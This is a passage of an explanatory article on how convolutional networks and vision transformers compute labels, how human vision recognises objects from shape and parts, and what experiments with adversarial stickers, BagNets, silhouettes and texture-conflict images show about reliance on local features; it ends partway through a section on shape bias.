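# Do image recognition systems see whole objects? Local features, and why occlusion, stickers and damage cause errors

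## How an image recogniser turns pixels into a label

An image recogniser is a trained system that assigns a label to an image or to an object in it. Recognisers can fail on objects that people recognise easily, such as a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put carefully computed stickers on a real stop sign, and a road-sign classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph of their stationary test. A natural explanation is that the classifier relied on local features, which are patterns in a small region such as an edge or a letter stroke, while a driver relies on the whole sign. Whether that is right depends on how such systems compute a label and on what "the whole" means.

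Two common designs for image recognisers are the convolutional network (CNN) and the vision transformer (ViT). A CNN processes an image in layers, each of which applies the same small filters at every position. A ViT cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. In *Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture for Stanford's computer vision course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) say that CNNs were dominant from roughly 2012 to 2020 and that transformers have been dominant since 2021. This section explains CNNs first because much of the research on stickers, texture and hidden parts concerns them.

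### Filters, feature maps and pooling

A photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 800 by 600 pixels is a block of 800 × 600 × 3 integers between 0 and 255, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Comparing these numbers directly is nearly useless for recognising what an image shows. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), another lecture for the same course, shows a photograph of a woman beside three altered copies: one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are the same numerical distance from the original. A useful recogniser has to compute intermediate values that stay stable when the image is shifted or tinted but change when the object changes.

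A convolutional neural network (CNN) computes local features with filters. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a filter five pixels wide and five high has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the 75 products and adds a constant. The result is large where the pixels match the pattern of the weights. The network then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until it has covered all 28 × 28 positions where the filter fits. The resulting grid, called a feature map, records how strongly one pattern is present at each position, so six filters produce six maps. The network then applies an activation function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Without this step, any number of layers would amount to a single linear operation.

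The next layer runs its filters over the six maps instead of the pixels, so it detects combinations of the earlier patterns. Training sets the filters' weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over many labelled pictures so that the correct labels become more probable. ImageNet, the usual training set in this research, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After training, first-layer filters often respond to edges at particular angles and to pairs of opposing colours. Li and colleagues note that deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes and letters.

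Between some of the layers, the network shrinks its maps by pooling. The common form, max pooling, keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block. A map with the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4 becomes a map with the rows 6 8 and 3 4. Pooling makes the network more tolerant of small shifts because it discards each number's exact position within its block. Many networks shrink their maps another way, by moving the filter two pixels at a time. The size of the step is called the stride.

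### From feature maps to a label

After its last convolutional layer the network holds a stack of small maps, 7 by 7 in the CNN GoogLeNet. Many CNNs then average each map over all its positions, which leaves one number per map: how much of this pattern the picture contains, wherever it is. A weighted sum of those numbers gives each class its raw score, or logit. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wrote the step out. If $a_k(p)$ is the value of map $k$ at position $p$, $N$ is the number of positions, and $w_{ck}$ is the weight that class $c$ gives to map $k$, then the logit of class $c$ is

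$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck} \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_p a_k(p) \right) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_p \left( \sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k(p) \right).$$

Zhou and colleagues use a plain sum instead of the average, which only changes the scale. In the right-hand form, the logit is a sum of contributions, one from each position, and plotting them over the picture shows where the evidence for a class came from. For one photograph of a domed building, the score for "dome" came from the round upper part and the score for "palace" from the flat lower part. For a hen, the score came mostly from the head.

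Under this formula, swapping all the values at two positions in the final maps would leave every logit unchanged. A network of this kind can therefore be sensitive to the arrangement of parts only through its earlier layers, which build information about the surroundings into the values at each position. Older CNNs such as AlexNet and VGGnet ended in layers with a separate weight for every position. When Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers in VGGnet with one more convolutional layer and an average, its error on ImageNet rose only from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent, so using position in the final stage helped little on this task.

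The last operation, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

where $j$ runs over all the classes. A worked example from a lecture by Krishna and Pratt (2026) has a picture of a cat, for which a three-class network gives the cat a logit of 3.2 and the other two classes 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the network gets the picture wrong with apparent confidence. Because of the exponential, modest changes in a logit have large effects. If some extra pattern in the picture added 2 to the cat's logit, its probability would go from 0.13 to 0.52 and the label would flip. The probabilities also sum to one over a fixed list of classes, whatever the picture shows; a photograph of something not on the list still gets a full set of them.

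Course slides from UC Berkeley define the standard training loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss doesn't depend on whether the network used parts, outlines or whole objects to reach that probability. If fur alone separates the cats from the other classes in the training pictures, the network can lower the loss by detecting only fur.

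### How much of the picture one unit depends on

Each number in a feature map is the output of one unit, and the unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. In a single layer of 3 × 3 filters the field is 3 pixels across. Add a second 3 × 3 layer, this time with a stride of 2. Each of its units reads three neighbouring units of the first layer, whose fields overlap and sit one pixel apart, so together they span 5 pixels. A third 3 × 3 layer reads three neighbouring units of the second. Because of the stride, the fields of those units sit two pixels apart, and the span is 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general rule for a network with $L$ layers, filter widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

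$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

For the three layers above, this gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 pixels. A stride enlarges the steps of every later layer, so fields grow fast in deep networks. By this rule, the final units have a field 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, 483 pixels in ResNet-50 and 1,027 pixels in the deeper ResNet-101. These networks typically work on images a little over 200 pixels wide, so the field of a final unit in either ResNet covers the entire image.

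That figure is an upper limit, and it is misleading because pixels near the centre of a field reach the unit by many more routes through the layers than pixels at its edge. In the three-layer example, the nine pixels along one dimension have 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 routes to the final unit. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 25 routes and a corner pixel has one. If all weights were equal, the central pixel would have 25 times the influence of a corner pixel.

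In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) calculated how each pixel's influence on a unit's output changes as layers are added. They measured influence by the derivative of the output with respect to the pixel, which is how strongly the output responds to a slight change in that pixel. For stacks of identical layers, influence approaches a bell curve (a Gaussian) around the centre of the field. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in direct proportion to that number, so the share of the field with much influence shrinks as the network deepens. The derivation needs simplifying assumptions about the weights, but measurements on networks with random weights came close to the predicted rates.

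Training widens the effective field, but it stays much smaller than the theoretical one. In a CNN that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, the theoretical field was 505 pixels across, while the effective one grew from about 100 pixels across before training to about 150 after. A disc 150 pixels across covers about 7 per cent of the theoretical square. Luo and colleagues studied single units, but a classifier adds up units from every position. The label can therefore still depend on the edges of the picture, although each item of evidence comes mostly from one neighbourhood.

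### Vision transformers

A ViT compares all parts of the image from the first layer of self-attention, without this gradual widening. The standard version in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16, flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers and maps the list to a vector with trained weights. To mark each patch's place in the image, it adds a second trained vector, called a position embedding. The vectors then pass through the self-attention layers. In each layer, the network computes how well every patch matches every other and replaces each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, giving better matches more weight. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel. An extra vector that belongs to no patch also takes part, and the network computes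 the logits from that vector's final state.

Any patch can therefore influence any other from the first layer on. In trained models, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers drew on most of the image, while others kept to short distances, much as early convolutional layers do. The typical distance grew with depth. The model has to learn spatial layout, because the position embeddings start out with no information about which patches are neighbours. Without these embeddings, a shuffled set of patches would produce the same output as the intact picture. After training, nearby patches had similar embeddings, and so did patches in the same row or column. This learning takes data, and transformers trained only on ImageNet did slightly worse than CNNs of comparable size. After pre-training on 300 million images, the best transformer reached 88.55 per cent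 accuracy on ImageNet, level with or ahead of the best CNNs of the time.

Vision-language models train on images together with text, and can match pictures to words or answer questions about them. They commonly use a ViT to process the image, so they can also draw on the whole picture, but their training signal is different, and results for one kind of model may not hold for another.

### Classifiers and detectors

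Everything so far describes a classifier, which takes a whole picture or a crop and returns a label. A car needs a detector, which also finds where each object is, because a road scene contains many things and the sign may occupy only a small part of it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) describes two standard designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes boxes that may contain objects, then classifies the contents of each, with "background" as one possible answer. YOLO divides an image of 448 by 448 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and predicts boxes and labels for the area around each cell. These predictions use features that cover much of the image, so pixels outside a box can affect the label of what is inside it.

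Detectors seldom place their boxes exactly. The usual measure of accuracy is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, and a common standard accepts 0.5 or more. The object may therefore be off-centre in its box, vary in scale and appear with some of its surroundings. The classifier in the stop-sign experiment had easier, more uniform input because the experimenters first cropped each sign out of the photograph. A classifier's failure is only indirect evidence about detectors.

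### Three meanings of "the whole object"

People who argue over whether recognisers respond to whole objects often have different properties in mind. The least demanding is that the output depends on the whole image. Most modern CNNs and all standard ViTs have this property, but so would a system that only tallied local features without recording where they were, since every region adds to the tally.

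A stronger claim is that the output depends on configuration, the way an object's parts are arranged relative to one another. An experimenter can test this by rearranging the parts without altering them and checking whether the label changes. A large receptive field or position embeddings allow the output to depend on configuration but do not guarantee that it will, because training reinforces any features that separate the classes, and local features alone may be enough.

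In the strongest sense, seeing a whole object means representing all of it, including any part that something else hides. People do this routinely when they see a dog behind a fence as one dog rather than a row of strips. A correct label does not prove that an image recogniser does the same. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) took a CNN whose training had weakened its texture bias, the tendency to follow surface pattern over outline when the two conflict. They trained a small extra network to draw the object's silhouette from the CNN's internal values. In one example, the CNN correctly labelled a bird, but the extra network could recover only part of the bird's outline, although nothing was hiding the rest. The missing information may have been present in a form that the small network could not extract, but the correct label evidently did not require an easily readable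 outline of the whole visible bird.

Human vision also begins with point measurements, so the common remark that image recognition systems only see pixels doesn't explain their errors or settle any of the three questions. Smithsonian magazine's *Computers Are Getting Much Better at Image Recognition* has a version of this remark, contrasting images made up of "actual objects" with images as "just a collection of pixels". The contrast is a fair description of what designers are aiming for. But each receptor in the retina responds only to the light that falls on one tiny spot, and people still recognise whole objects. Unlike a camera, the eye samples fine detail only near the centre of gaze, but that is a difference in how the measurements are spaced. In both brains and networks, dependence on the whole image, on configuration or on a completed object can arise only in later processing.

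## How people recognise objects from shape, parts and typical appearance

Psychologists disagree about what the brain builds from the eye's local measurements. Experiments partly support the common belief that people recognise whole objects. People use outlines and the arrangement of parts, and they routinely see a half-hidden thing as complete. But they can also name an object from a small fragment, and they take longer or make more mistakes when an object looks unusual.

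### Typical members and preferred views

The paradigm appearance of a kind of thing is how it typically looks when complete, undamaged and seen from a familiar angle. For a stop sign in most countries, this is a red octagon facing the driver, with the word STOP in white. The idea draws on psychological research on typical members of categories and on preferred views.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that people organise categories around prototypes, so that some members are better examples than others. The same animal can be called an animal, a bear, a grizzly bear or Gentle Ben. "Bear" is the name that comes most readily, and Rosch and colleagues called its level the basic level. Tarr and Vuong, in *Visual Object Recognition*, describe an exception for atypical members of a category. Most people call a sparrow a bird, but they call a pelican a pelican because it looks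 so unlike a typical bird.

Palmer, Rosch and Chase (1981) showed people various objects from many angles. *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) reports that these participants generally recognised objects best from a three-quarter front view, which they also preferred. Palmer and colleagues called this view the canonical orientation.

### Recognition by components

People can recognise most objects from different angles, in poor light or with pieces missing, and Biederman proposed a theory to explain how. According to the theory, the visual system first extracts edges, producing something like a line drawing. It divides the drawing where the outline turns sharply inward, such as where a handle meets a cup. It then matches each piece to one of 36 simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, which Biederman called geons. Finally, it compares the geons and their arrangement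 with descriptions in memory. The arrangement matters because the same cylinder and curved handle make a cup if the handle is on the side and a pail if it is across the top.

The visual system can identify a geon without precise measurement, using only a few either-or properties of its edges, such as whether a line is straight or curved and whether two lines are parallel. Biederman and Bar (1999) contrast these with properties such as the degree of curvature or the ratio of length to width, which change in the image when an object rotates in depth. The theory therefore predicts that a new viewing angle should barely affect recognition as long as the same geons stay visible. It also predicts that a few geons should be enough to recognise an object, and that colour and texture should matter little.

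Biederman tested the second prediction with line drawings of 36 common objects, each shown to 48 people for a tenth of a second. Some of the objects needed six or nine parts to look complete, but participants still named them correctly almost 90 per cent of the time when the drawings showed only three or four parts. Biederman nearly always kept the largest parts, so the figure doesn't apply to an obstacle that hides parts at random.

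To test whether colour and texture help people recognise objects, Biederman and Ju compared line drawings with full-colour photographs. People named the photographs 11 milliseconds faster but made slightly more errors. Colour did not help even for objects with a characteristic colour, such as bananas. The test used isolated objects with clear edges, and Biederman expected colour to help more where edges are hard to find. He also suggested that people identify materials such as water and sand mainly by their surface.

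People can often recognise an object from its outline alone. *Evaluating the contribution of shape attributes to recognition* shows a monkey that remains recognisable as a silhouette, and even as a string of dots along the silhouette's edge. The dotted version is hard to explain with a theory based on edges, since people may recognise the monkey without first joining the dots into lines.

### Which parts of an outline people need

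Biederman and Blickle deleted pieces of outline from drawings of 35 objects in two ways. In the "recoverable" versions, the gaps fell in the middle of lines, so a viewer could fill them by continuing a straight line or smooth curve. In the "nonrecoverable" versions, the gaps fell where parts meet, and the remaining lines seemed to run from one part into the next. For example, the curve of a cup's handle continued smoothly into the back of the rim.

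People named the recoverable drawings accurately if they had enough time, but got 65 per cent wrong when they saw them for only a tenth of a second. The median error rate for the nonrecoverable drawings was 100 per cent, and for most objects it did not improve even when people had five seconds to look. Participants who had seen the intact drawings beforehand still got more than 60 per cent wrong.

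People can recognise objects without the junctions between lines if they have long enough to look. In a follow-up with 18 objects, Biederman and Blickle removed 25, 45 or 65 per cent of the outline, either around the junctions or in the middle of lines, but this time the remaining lines did not bridge separate parts. With 65 per cent removed and a tenth of a second to look, people made 54 per cent errors when the junctions were missing and 31 per cent when the middles were. After three-quarters of a second, errors were below 10 per cent in both cases.

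Losing the junctions therefore slows recognition, while lines that suggest the wrong parts can prevent it. The evidence for the second effect is less clear, because the nonrecoverable drawings also contained altered junctions and misleading symmetry. The follow-up was never published separately, according to *Identification of everyday objects on the basis of fragmented outline versions*, so its figures come from Biederman's own summary. Still, the amount of missing outline is evidently a poor guide to how hard an object will be for a person to recognise.

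### Stored views

Michael Tarr, Heinrich Bülthoff and others proposed a different account, in which people remember objects much as they looked when they saw them, including their surface appearance. The visual system would then either transform a new image to match a stored view or estimate how well the image fits several stored views. If so, recognition should get slower or less accurate as an object turns away from its familiar views.

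The experiments that Biederman reviewed gave mixed results on whether viewing angle affects how quickly people name objects. Bartram (1974) found that people who had named a familiar object named it just as quickly when the next picture showed it from another angle. Jolicoeur (1985) found that naming took longer the further an object was from upright. Biederman argued that this happens because turning an object over changes which part is on top, and so changes the arrangement the viewer has to match. Bartram's result is also inconclusive, because people may have stored many views of a familiar object, as Biederman acknowledged.

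Tarr and Vuong attribute much of the dispute to how fine a distinction each side wants to explain. Biederman's theory concerns how people tell a bear from a chair. Proponents of stored views also want to explain how people tell a grizzly from a brown bear, and the two animals have much the same large parts in the same places.

In both accounts, the arrangement of features matters. Tarr and Vuong also consider a scheme in which the visual system records which features are present but not where they are, so that a face is "a jumble of features". They see obvious problems with this scheme, but think it may deserve more credit than it gets if the features are rich and numerous enough. The scheme resembles the averaging step at the end of many CNNs.

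### Faces

Faces provide the strongest evidence for holistic processing, in which people perceive the parts together rather than one by one. Turning a face upside down leaves every feature visible but makes the face much harder to recognise, and inversion usually impairs recognition of faces more than of other objects. In the composite-face task, an experimenter puts the top half of one person's face on the bottom half of another's. Participants find it harder to identify the top half when the halves are aligned than when they are offset, because the aligned halves look like a single new face.

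Emoticons separate features from arrangement even more clearly. The marks in :-) are a colon, a hyphen and a bracket, and none of them looks like part of a face by itself. *Emojis influence autobiographical memory retrieval from reading words* describes an experiment on the N170, an electrical brain response associated with faces. Inverting real faces made the response larger or later, but inverting emoticons made it smaller, which suggests that people then saw the marks as punctuation rather than as a face. An arrangement can also mislead people. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) describes seeing faces in face-like objects as a typical human experience.

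The arrangement of parts does not have to be exact. Gilad-Gutnick, Harmatz and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing Facial Slivers*, found that 40 people were unexpectedly good at recognising faces distorted into needle-like shapes. Squeezing a face changes its proportions but leaves the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth. Researchers still dispute whether the brain has a separate mechanism for faces, so it is uncertain how far this applies to a road sign.

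### Seeing hidden objects as complete

Most objects in ordinary scenes are partly hidden (Kellman, 2003), but people still see them as complete, such as a dog behind a fence. Psychologists call this amodal completion, a term that goes back to Michotte, Thinès and Crabbé (1964). The image is also consistent with a "mosaic" reading, which Van Lier (1999) contrasts with completion. In this reading, the visible shapes fit together like tiles and nothing continues behind anything else, but people prefer the completed version.

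In 1991 Kellman and Shipley proposed a rule for which edges people join when an obstacle hides the place where they would meet. *Complete mergeability and amodal completion* (Tse, 1999) summarises the rule as saying that two edges are "relatable", and people join them, if their straight-line extensions behind the obstacle meet at a right or obtuse angle. The sides of a stop sign meet at 135 degrees, so by this rule people should connect the two sides when a leaf covers the corner between them. The sides of a triangular give-way sign meet at 60 degrees, so the rule by itself would leave them unconnected.

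The rule depends only on the positions and directions of edges, so it also applies to shapes the viewer has never seen. In demonstrations from Kellman Lab's *Visual Perception of Contours, Surfaces, and Objects*, people see separate fragments once the visible edges are no longer relatable. Shipley and Kellman (1992) compared partly hidden figures with illusory ones, in which people see an edge across a blank gap. The more strongly people saw the pieces of a hidden figure as one object, the more clearly they saw edges in the matching illusory figure, and the correlation was nearly perfect. Shipley and Kellman concluded that one process produces both effects. Kellman, Garrigan and Shipley (2005) later extended the rule to edges in three dimensions. Tse argues, however, that relatable edges are neither necessary nor sufficient for completion, which would make the rule incomplete.

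People don't always mentally fill in the missing parts of an object before they recognise it. Biederman and colleagues compared drawings that lacked whole parts with drawings that had lost the same amount of outline in small gaps. When the drawings were shown for 65 milliseconds, people did better with those that lacked whole parts. At 200 milliseconds, they named the drawings with gaps faster, presumably because they had had time to fill in the gaps. Biederman doubted that viewers add whole missing parts before recognition, since they would need to know what the object was to know which parts to add. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a person or a recognition system has completed the object.

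### The smallest fragments that people can name

In *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues measured how little of a picture people need to recognise the object in it. About 14,000 online participants viewed 3,553 patches cut from ten greyscale images, each showing a different kind of object. Participants had no time limit, but each saw only one patch from each image, so nobody could use a larger patch to make sense of a smaller one.

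The researchers started with large patches. Whenever people could recognise a patch, the researchers made five slightly reduced versions of it, by cropping it or lowering its resolution, and showed them to new participants. A patch counted as a minimal recognisable configuration, or minimal image, if at least half of the viewers recognised it but fewer than half recognised each of its five reduced versions.

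Recognition rates fell by an average of 57 percentage points between a minimal image and the worst of its five reduced versions, although the two looked very similar. People evidently don't need to see most of an object to recognise it, but within a small fragment they depend on particular details, and losing one can make the fragment unrecognisable. A complete picture hides this dependence because it contains so much other evidence.

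Ullman and colleagues then tested five computer models on the same patches: a model of the primate visual system called HMAX, three older computer-vision methods and a deep CNN. The models were worse than people at recognising minimal images and showed no comparable drop in recognition for the reduced versions. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, report that the recognition gap between the minimal and reduced images in this comparison was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the algorithms. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

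Funke and colleagues objected that human answers had determined which patches counted as minimal. They ran a similar search using the answers of a CNN whose final units have receptive fields only 33 pixels wide. The network's gap on its own minimal images was 0.99. This probably overstates how abrupt the network's threshold is, because the gap measures the change in the probability of the correct class, and softmax magnifies modest changes in the logits. The objection still undermines the claim that only people have sharp thresholds, since networks can also name small fragments, though different ones from those people need.

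Ullman and colleagues also suspected that people use knowledge of an object to interpret the details of a fragment. Casile, Cordier and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 12 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains for medical reasons (*Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*). The patients seldom recognised the reduced versions at first. After seeing the minimal images and the full pictures, they recognised the same reduced versions almost as well as the minimal images. Each block of trials used only two kinds of object, so some of the improvement may have come from memory and from ruling out the other object.

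The recordings are more direct evidence. When patients recognised a minimal image, the frontal lobe began to influence the temporal lobe, which is important for object recognition, at a median of 96 milliseconds. Influence in the other direction began at a median of 312 milliseconds. Casile and colleagues interpret this as information about the object's identity being sent back to visual areas. A standard CNN cannot do this because it passes information only from pixels towards the label. Recognising easier pictures may not require this feedback. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* cites responses within 150 to 200 milliseconds, which leave little time for it.

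The models in Ullman's study are now old, but newer models that recognise objects well can still lack other visual abilities that people have. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports that three vision-language models matched or beat people on straightforward recognition but did badly on most tests of simpler visual abilities, including some with rotated or fragmented objects. Such tests may be unlike anything in the models' training data, which could partly explain the failures.

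### Adversarial images and people

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by optimisation, so that a model gets it wrong. For instance, a model may label a slightly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". People usually notice a little noise at most, but the alterations can affect them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, selected alterations that fooled many different models and found that they influenced which class people chose when they had little time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that subtle alterations influenced people.

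Researchers also disagree about whether people can predict how a machine will label such an image. In the experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, participants reliably anticipated the machine's label for collages, patterns like television static, handwritten digits, photographs and 3D objects. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell almost to chance under tighter controls. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers.

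Even if the agreement is real, guessing how a machine will label an image is different from making the same mistake. The results of Elsayed and Veerabadran are harder to dismiss because they concern people's own perception. They show that some of the patterns that sway networks also shift people's choices, but this effect is much weaker than a driver reading a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign.

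### What a driver knows about stop signs

A driver also knows things that an image of the sign doesn't show, such as that stop signs stand beside the road at junctions. A driver approaching a junction therefore expects one and has few alternatives to consider. Biederman distinguished this kind of inference from the initial recognition of an isolated, unexpected object. His example of such inference was finding a particular shirt in a laundry pile from a bit of fabric, which works because there are only so many shirts it could be.

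Drivers know the conventions too. In the United States only stop signs are red octagons, so drivers can identify one by its outline even if the letters are illegible. In Japan the stop sign is an upside-down red triangle, which visitors have to learn. Drivers also understand that a sticker is separate from the sign it is stuck to, and that whoever put it there had no authority to change the rule.

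The road-sign classifier that output "Speed Limit 45" had only a cropped sign and a fixed list of labels. Some of its disadvantage compared with people therefore came from missing context and knowledge rather than from how it processed shape. A fair test of perception alone would show people the same crops for a fraction of a second and have them choose from the same labels.

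## What recognisers can do with small patches and textures alone

Before deep learning, the most successful recognisers worked much like the "jumble of features" that Tarr and Vuong considered for human vision. They sorted small pieces of a picture into types, counted the pieces of each type without recording where they were, and chose a label from the counts. On ImageNet, these bag-of-features systems reached up to 75 per cent top-5 accuracy, a lenient measure that accepts an answer if the right label is among the system's five most probable. CNNs do much better, and the usual explanation was that they assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Several experiments published in 2018 and 2019 cast doubt on that explanation, although later work has questioned some of those experiments.

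### Labelling a picture from separate patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a CNN that cannot use the large-scale arrangement of parts. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which do not enlarge the receptive field. In the three versions they made, each final unit depends on a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels across in a picture 224 pixels across. The squares overlap and together cover the picture. The network computes a score for every class in each square, then averages each class's scores over all the squares to get its logit.

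Ordinary deep CNNs and BagNet both compute a logit by averaging contributions from different positions. In a deep CNN each contribution may depend on the entire picture, while in BagNet it depends on one small square. BagNet therefore adds up evidence regardless of how the pieces fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a model, a picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

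BagNets nevertheless do well on ImageNet. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured a top-5 accuracy of 70.0 per cent with 9-pixel squares, 80.3 per cent with 17-pixel squares and 86.4 per cent with 33-pixel squares, compared with 92.9 per cent for an unmodified ResNet-50. A 33-pixel square covers about 2 per cent of the picture, and a 9-pixel square less than 0.2 per cent. The gap between BagNets and ResNet-50 is wider if only the first answer counts. *PatchGuard* (2020), which uses BagNets to limit how much evidence an adversarial patch can alter, reports 56.5 per cent for the 17-pixel version and 76.1 per cent for ResNet-50.

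Because the scores are added together, we can see exactly which squares produced a label. BagNets identified book jackets mainly by their text, so they confused them with T-shirts and websites that had writing on them. They identified flamingos by their beaks and bridegrooms by where the suit meets the neck. For the tench, a large fish, strong evidence often came from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the training photographs hold the fish up. In one picture, both the 33-pixel BagNet and an ordinary CNN, VGG-16, mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the squares with the most evidence for "apple" showed the edges of sliced cucumber.

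The accuracy figures show that small patches contain enough evidence to label most ImageNet images correctly, but ordinary CNNs may still use the whole picture. Brendel and Bethge therefore looked for signs that ordinary networks also add up evidence from separate patches. In a BagNet, covering two well-separated regions changes a logit by exactly the sum of the changes from covering each one alone. VGG-16 came close to this once the regions were more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, the effect of one region depended more on what was in the others.

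They also used BagNet's scores to choose which parts of a picture to cover for other networks. They covered 100 small squares, about 13 per cent of the picture, and measured the probability the network still gave to its original top class. With squares chosen using the 17-pixel BagNet, this probability averaged 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for the deeper ResNet-152. Covering squares chosen by any of four standard methods, which had access to the tested network's internals, lowered the probability less. Ordinary networks therefore need many of the same patches as BagNets. But a network that used the arrangement of parts would need those patches too, so the test shows where the evidence is but not how the network combines it.

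Another test scrambled pictures into texture-like versions that kept the statistics of a network's features but lost the layout of the object. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. The technique did not work for ResNet or DenseNet, another deep CNN design, for reasons researchers had not fully explained. Overall, the evidence that an ordinary CNN resembles a bag of local features is good for VGG-16 and weaker for the deeper networks that followed it.

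### Silhouettes, glass figurines and scrambled shapes

A more direct test is to remove an object's usual surface and see whether a network can still recognise its shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, did this with two CNNs trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and VGG-19. They counted an object as recognised if the correct label was among the network's five most probable out of 1,000. People had no trouble with any of the pictures. VGG-19, the better of the two networks, recognised 20 of 40 black silhouettes but only 2 of 40 outline drawings and 2 of 20 glass figurines. It often labelled the outline drawings "envelope", and its top label for a glass polar bear was "can opener".

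VGG-19's score depended on the colour of the silhouettes, which would make no difference to a system that relied on outlines alone. The score fell from 20 to 7 when the same silhouettes were white on black, and to 9 when they were red on white. VGG-19 recognised a black cannon, for example, but its top five answers for a red one included "fire engine" and not "cannon".

Baker and colleagues also filled the 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, so that a teapot had the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's top five labels included the shape's label for 8 pictures and the texture's label for 7, so neither cue was enough for most pictures. The network gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's label for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that man-made objects often have a distinctive piece of outline, such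 as the claw of a hammer. Two animals tend to have similar pieces of outline and to differ in larger proportions, such as the length of the neck compared with the body.

To test the effects of local outline and overall shape separately, the researchers made two altered versions of six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. In the first, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. VGG-19 still had the right label in its top five for five of the six. Ten people who saw each scrambled shape for one second named 28 per cent correctly, and 37 per cent with unlimited time. In the second, the researchers kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-toothed edge. VGG-19 got none of these right, while ten other people named 92 per cent correctly after one second.

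The contrast is striking, but it rests on six shapes, and the scoring favoured the network. VGG-19 was marked correct if any of its five answers was right, while people had to write down a single name. Some people may also have recognised a part but hesitated to name an object that was clearly in pieces. One described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar. The jagged edges removed the original curves and also resembled curly fur, and VGG-19 often answered with dog breeds such as poodles. Its failure may therefore be due as much to this misleading resemblance as to the loss of the curves.

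Silhouettes contain no surface texture, so VGG-19 must have recognised them from something in their outlines. It also recognised scrambled silhouettes, which suggests that it relied mostly on short pieces of contour. Local features therefore include bits of shape as well as texture, a distinction that became important in the later debate.

### Pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another

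The best-known evidence for texture bias comes from Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict test. They made the pictures by style transfer, which gradually adjusts an image until it resembles two others in different ways. The image's values in a CNN's feature maps match those of one picture, which preserves the layout of edges. The correlations between its feature maps, regardless of position, match those of the other picture, which reproduces the surface pattern. The result might be a cat with the skin of an elephant.

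The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. The textures came from 48 other photographs. Those for animals usually showed skin or fur, and those for man-made objects often showed many copies, such as rows of bottles. The researchers kept only source photographs that all four CNNs in the main test labelled correctly. They combined the two sets into 1,280 images, of which 1,200 had a shape and a texture from different categories.

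If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

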